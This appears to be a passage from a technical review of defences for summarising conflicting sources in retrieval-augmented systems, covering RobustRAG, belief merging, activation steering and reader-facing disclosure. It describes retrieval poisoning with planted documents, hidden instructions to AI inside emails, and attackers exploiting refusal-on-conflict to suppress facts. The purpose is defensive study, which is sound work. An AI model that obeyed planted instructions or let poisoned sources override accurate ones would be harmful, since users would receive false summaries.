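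For these reviews, the method amounts to a majority vote on each aspect, although Aghaebe and colleagues present it as an alternative to majority voting. Suppose 50 critics liked the plot and 44 didn't. The verdict "good" contradicts 44 critics and "bad" contradicts 50, so the method chooses "good". The model then writes that the plot is engaging and omits the view of the other 44 critics. Only an exact tie produces a mixed verdict. The general method can include rules that link one aspect to another, which would make it more than a set of separate votes, but the film experiment used none.

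The high contrast scores are therefore puzzling. The judge, GPT-4.1, may have scored contrasts between aspects, such as strong acting and a weak script, as if they were disagreements between critics. In the published example, about the film *The Words*, the summaries written from merged verdicts praise the acting and criticise the plot, but none mentions that critics disagreed about either.

A simple change would be to give the writing model the counts as well as the verdicts, so that the summary could show that critics were nearly evenly split on the plot. The method would still depend on honest sources, since three planted reviews out of five can reverse any verdict. It also needs a list of aspects in advance, which is easy to write for films but hard for an inbox.

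### Answering from each document separately

RobustRAG (called Certified Robust RAG in the comparison with attention filtering) limits the influence of any one document by having the model answer from each document separately. The keyword version counts how many answers contain each important word, keeps the common words, and has the model write a final answer from them. The decoding version combines the next-token probabilities that the model computes from each document.

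Isolation lets designers prove a minimum answer quality for a given question, whatever the attacker writes, as long as the number of planted documents stays within a stated maximum. Suppose at most two of ten documents are planted, and the system keeps a word only if it appears in at least three answers. The system then can't keep "Fuji" unless the answer from at least one sound document also contains it. If "Everest" appeared in at least five of the original ten answers, it still appears in at least three after the attacker replaces two documents, so the system keeps it.

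The guarantee no longer holds if a third document is planted. No guarantee of this kind could apply in the attack benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, because nearly all the texts the model read were planted. The guarantee also doesn't cover questions that few of the sound documents answer correctly.

In the later tests by Choudhary and colleagues, the keyword version stopped most attacks but lowered accuracy by about five points when there was no attack.

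The loss would probably be greater for summaries, because a good summary includes facts that only one source provides. For example, only one of the six sources on the school day might warn about lost sleep. A rule that keeps only what several documents repeat would delete that warning and make the sources appear to agree. RobustRAG is best suited to checking a short, disputed fact within a summary, such as a name, date or dose.

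### Steering the activations

Yang and colleagues try to correct a model's preference for the first document by changing its activations. For a sample of document sets, they record the last token's activations when the model reads all the documents together and when it reads each one alone. The average of the separate readings, $\bar\mu$, represents equal treatment. The average activation for the combined documents, $\bar c$, tends to lie closer to the first document. The steering direction at each layer is

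$$u = \frac{\bar\mu - \bar c}{\lVert \bar\mu - \bar c\rVert}$$

and the method adds $u$ to the model's activations while it writes. For example, suppose that activations have only two numbers and that the separate readings of two documents are (4, 0) and (0, 2). Their centre is (2, 1). If the combined reading is (3.5, 0.5), the direction towards the centre is (−0.95, 0.32), and adding it gives (2.55, 0.82). The model is now closer to treating the documents equally.

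The team used a fifth of the data to find the direction and tested on the rest. The table shows the results of steering every token. A lower Balance score means a summary draws more evenly on its documents.

| Measure and conflict type | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Balance, ambiguity | 41.5 → 30.8 | 39.8 → 28.8 |
| Balance, granularity | 34.4 → 25.8 | 21.8 → 24.0 |
| Balance, perspective | 36.9 → 27.7 | 34.5 → 32.0 |
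| Accuracy, misinformation | 27.5% → 35.4% | 51.8% → 56.0% |
| Accuracy, temporal | 19.5% → 38.7% | 63.2% → 64.1% |
| Accuracy, inferential | 24.8% → 37.0% | 35.7% → 45.7% |

On perspective conflicts, the steered Llama model wrote more balanced summaries than unsteered GPT-5 (27.7 against 29.8). Steering helped GPT-OSS-20B less consistently and made its summaries of granularity conflicts slightly less balanced. It also made Llama's answers to the reasoning questions slightly less faithful to the documents.

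Steering treats all documents equally, which suits a difference of opinion but is dangerous with planted text. The accuracy gain on misinformation probably comes from cases where the false document would otherwise have had too much influence, for instance because it came first. When the accurate documents already dominate, equal treatment gives the false one more influence. A system should therefore identify the cause of the conflict first, and steer only if all the documents belong in the summary. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, and nobody has tested it on models larger than 20 billion parameters.

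### A correct minority, or only one source

TTS, belief merging and RobustRAG all depend on some form of agreement, so a single correct source that contradicts all the others will usually be overruled. Jiang and colleagues accept this, arguing that if ten sources assert one thing and one asserts another, the pattern of agreement gives no reason to favour the one. A claim that no other source mentions is less likely to be overruled, because TTS counts silence as neither agreement nor disagreement.

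The TTS paper proposes giving more weight to agreement with reputable sources, and suggests that one trusted dissenter could then outweigh many weak sources. The formula doesn't allow this, because the weights apply to a source's peers, and a source that contradicts every peer on every claim can't score above 0 whatever the weights are. A trusted dissenter would lower the others' scores, but TTS would still exclude it. To protect such a source, the system would have to admit it regardless of its score or send the dispute to a person.

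With only one source, none of the four methods has anything to compare. TTS has no other documents to draw claims from, belief merging returns the source's own verdict, RobustRAG has only one answer to combine, and steering has no imbalance to correct.

The model's memory is one remaining check. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TCR that gives the model three numbers before it answers. They measure whether the document is on topic, whether it is factually consistent with the question, and whether the model could answer unaided. With TCR, the rate at which misleading text overrode the model was 29.3 percentage points lower than with an ordinary prompt.

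This could catch a lone Fuji page, but not a claim like Germain's, on a subject the model knows nothing about. The system can then search again for an independent source. If it finds none, the summary should make that clear.

### What to show the reader

A summary of disputed sources should at least attribute claims to their sources. Writing "Germain's own website ranks him first" instead of "Germain is the top-ranked competitor" shows readers why they might doubt the ranking. A link at the end of the paragraph is less effective because few readers follow it. Counting sources can also mislead, since "four sources agree" suggests four independent checks when all four may have copied one press release.

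If the disagreement is real, the summary should explain what it is about. "Sources differ on school hours" is accurate but doesn't help the reader. It would be better to write that a Chicago programme raised maths results, that paediatricians warn about lost sleep, and that these are different effects of a longer school day. If the sources differ only because some are older, one clause is enough, as in "Everest is 8,849 metres high, though older pages give 8,848."

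Such notes add little to accuracy. Removing them from ConflictRAG's answers lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, but the answers' transparency rating fell from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. A language model gave those ratings, so they don't show whether people read or understand the notes.

When the system has ruled out a claim as false, it is usually better to leave the claim out of the summary and record it for whoever maintains the collection. Attributing the claim ("one source names Mount Fuji") would keep it in the summary and suggest that the question is open. The reader should still be told if they might act on the document itself. For example, someone whose assistant finds hidden instructions in an email needs to know which email contains them.

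A system should warn readers only after a person or a second detector has checked the alarm. If most alarms are false, as in the earlier example, and every flagged summary carries a warning, readers will soon learn to ignore the warnings. A warning should also be specific. "One of the five pages contained instructions to AI systems, and this summary leaves that page out" is more useful than a general notice that AI can make mistakes.

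Refusing to answer is sometimes right. For a question about a drug dose, for example, a refusal does much less harm than a wrong number. On a set of 300 Natural Questions, the TTS summaries gave 212 right answers, 53 wrong answers and 35 refusals. The plain summaries gave 232 wrong answers and no refusals.

A system that refuses whenever its sources conflict gives attackers an easy way to suppress a fact. A single contradictory page can stop the answer, even if its false claim is unconvincing. The system can limit the damage by refusing to settle only the disputed point. It can still report everything the sources support, identify the point they leave unsettled, and direct the reader to the documents that disagree about it.
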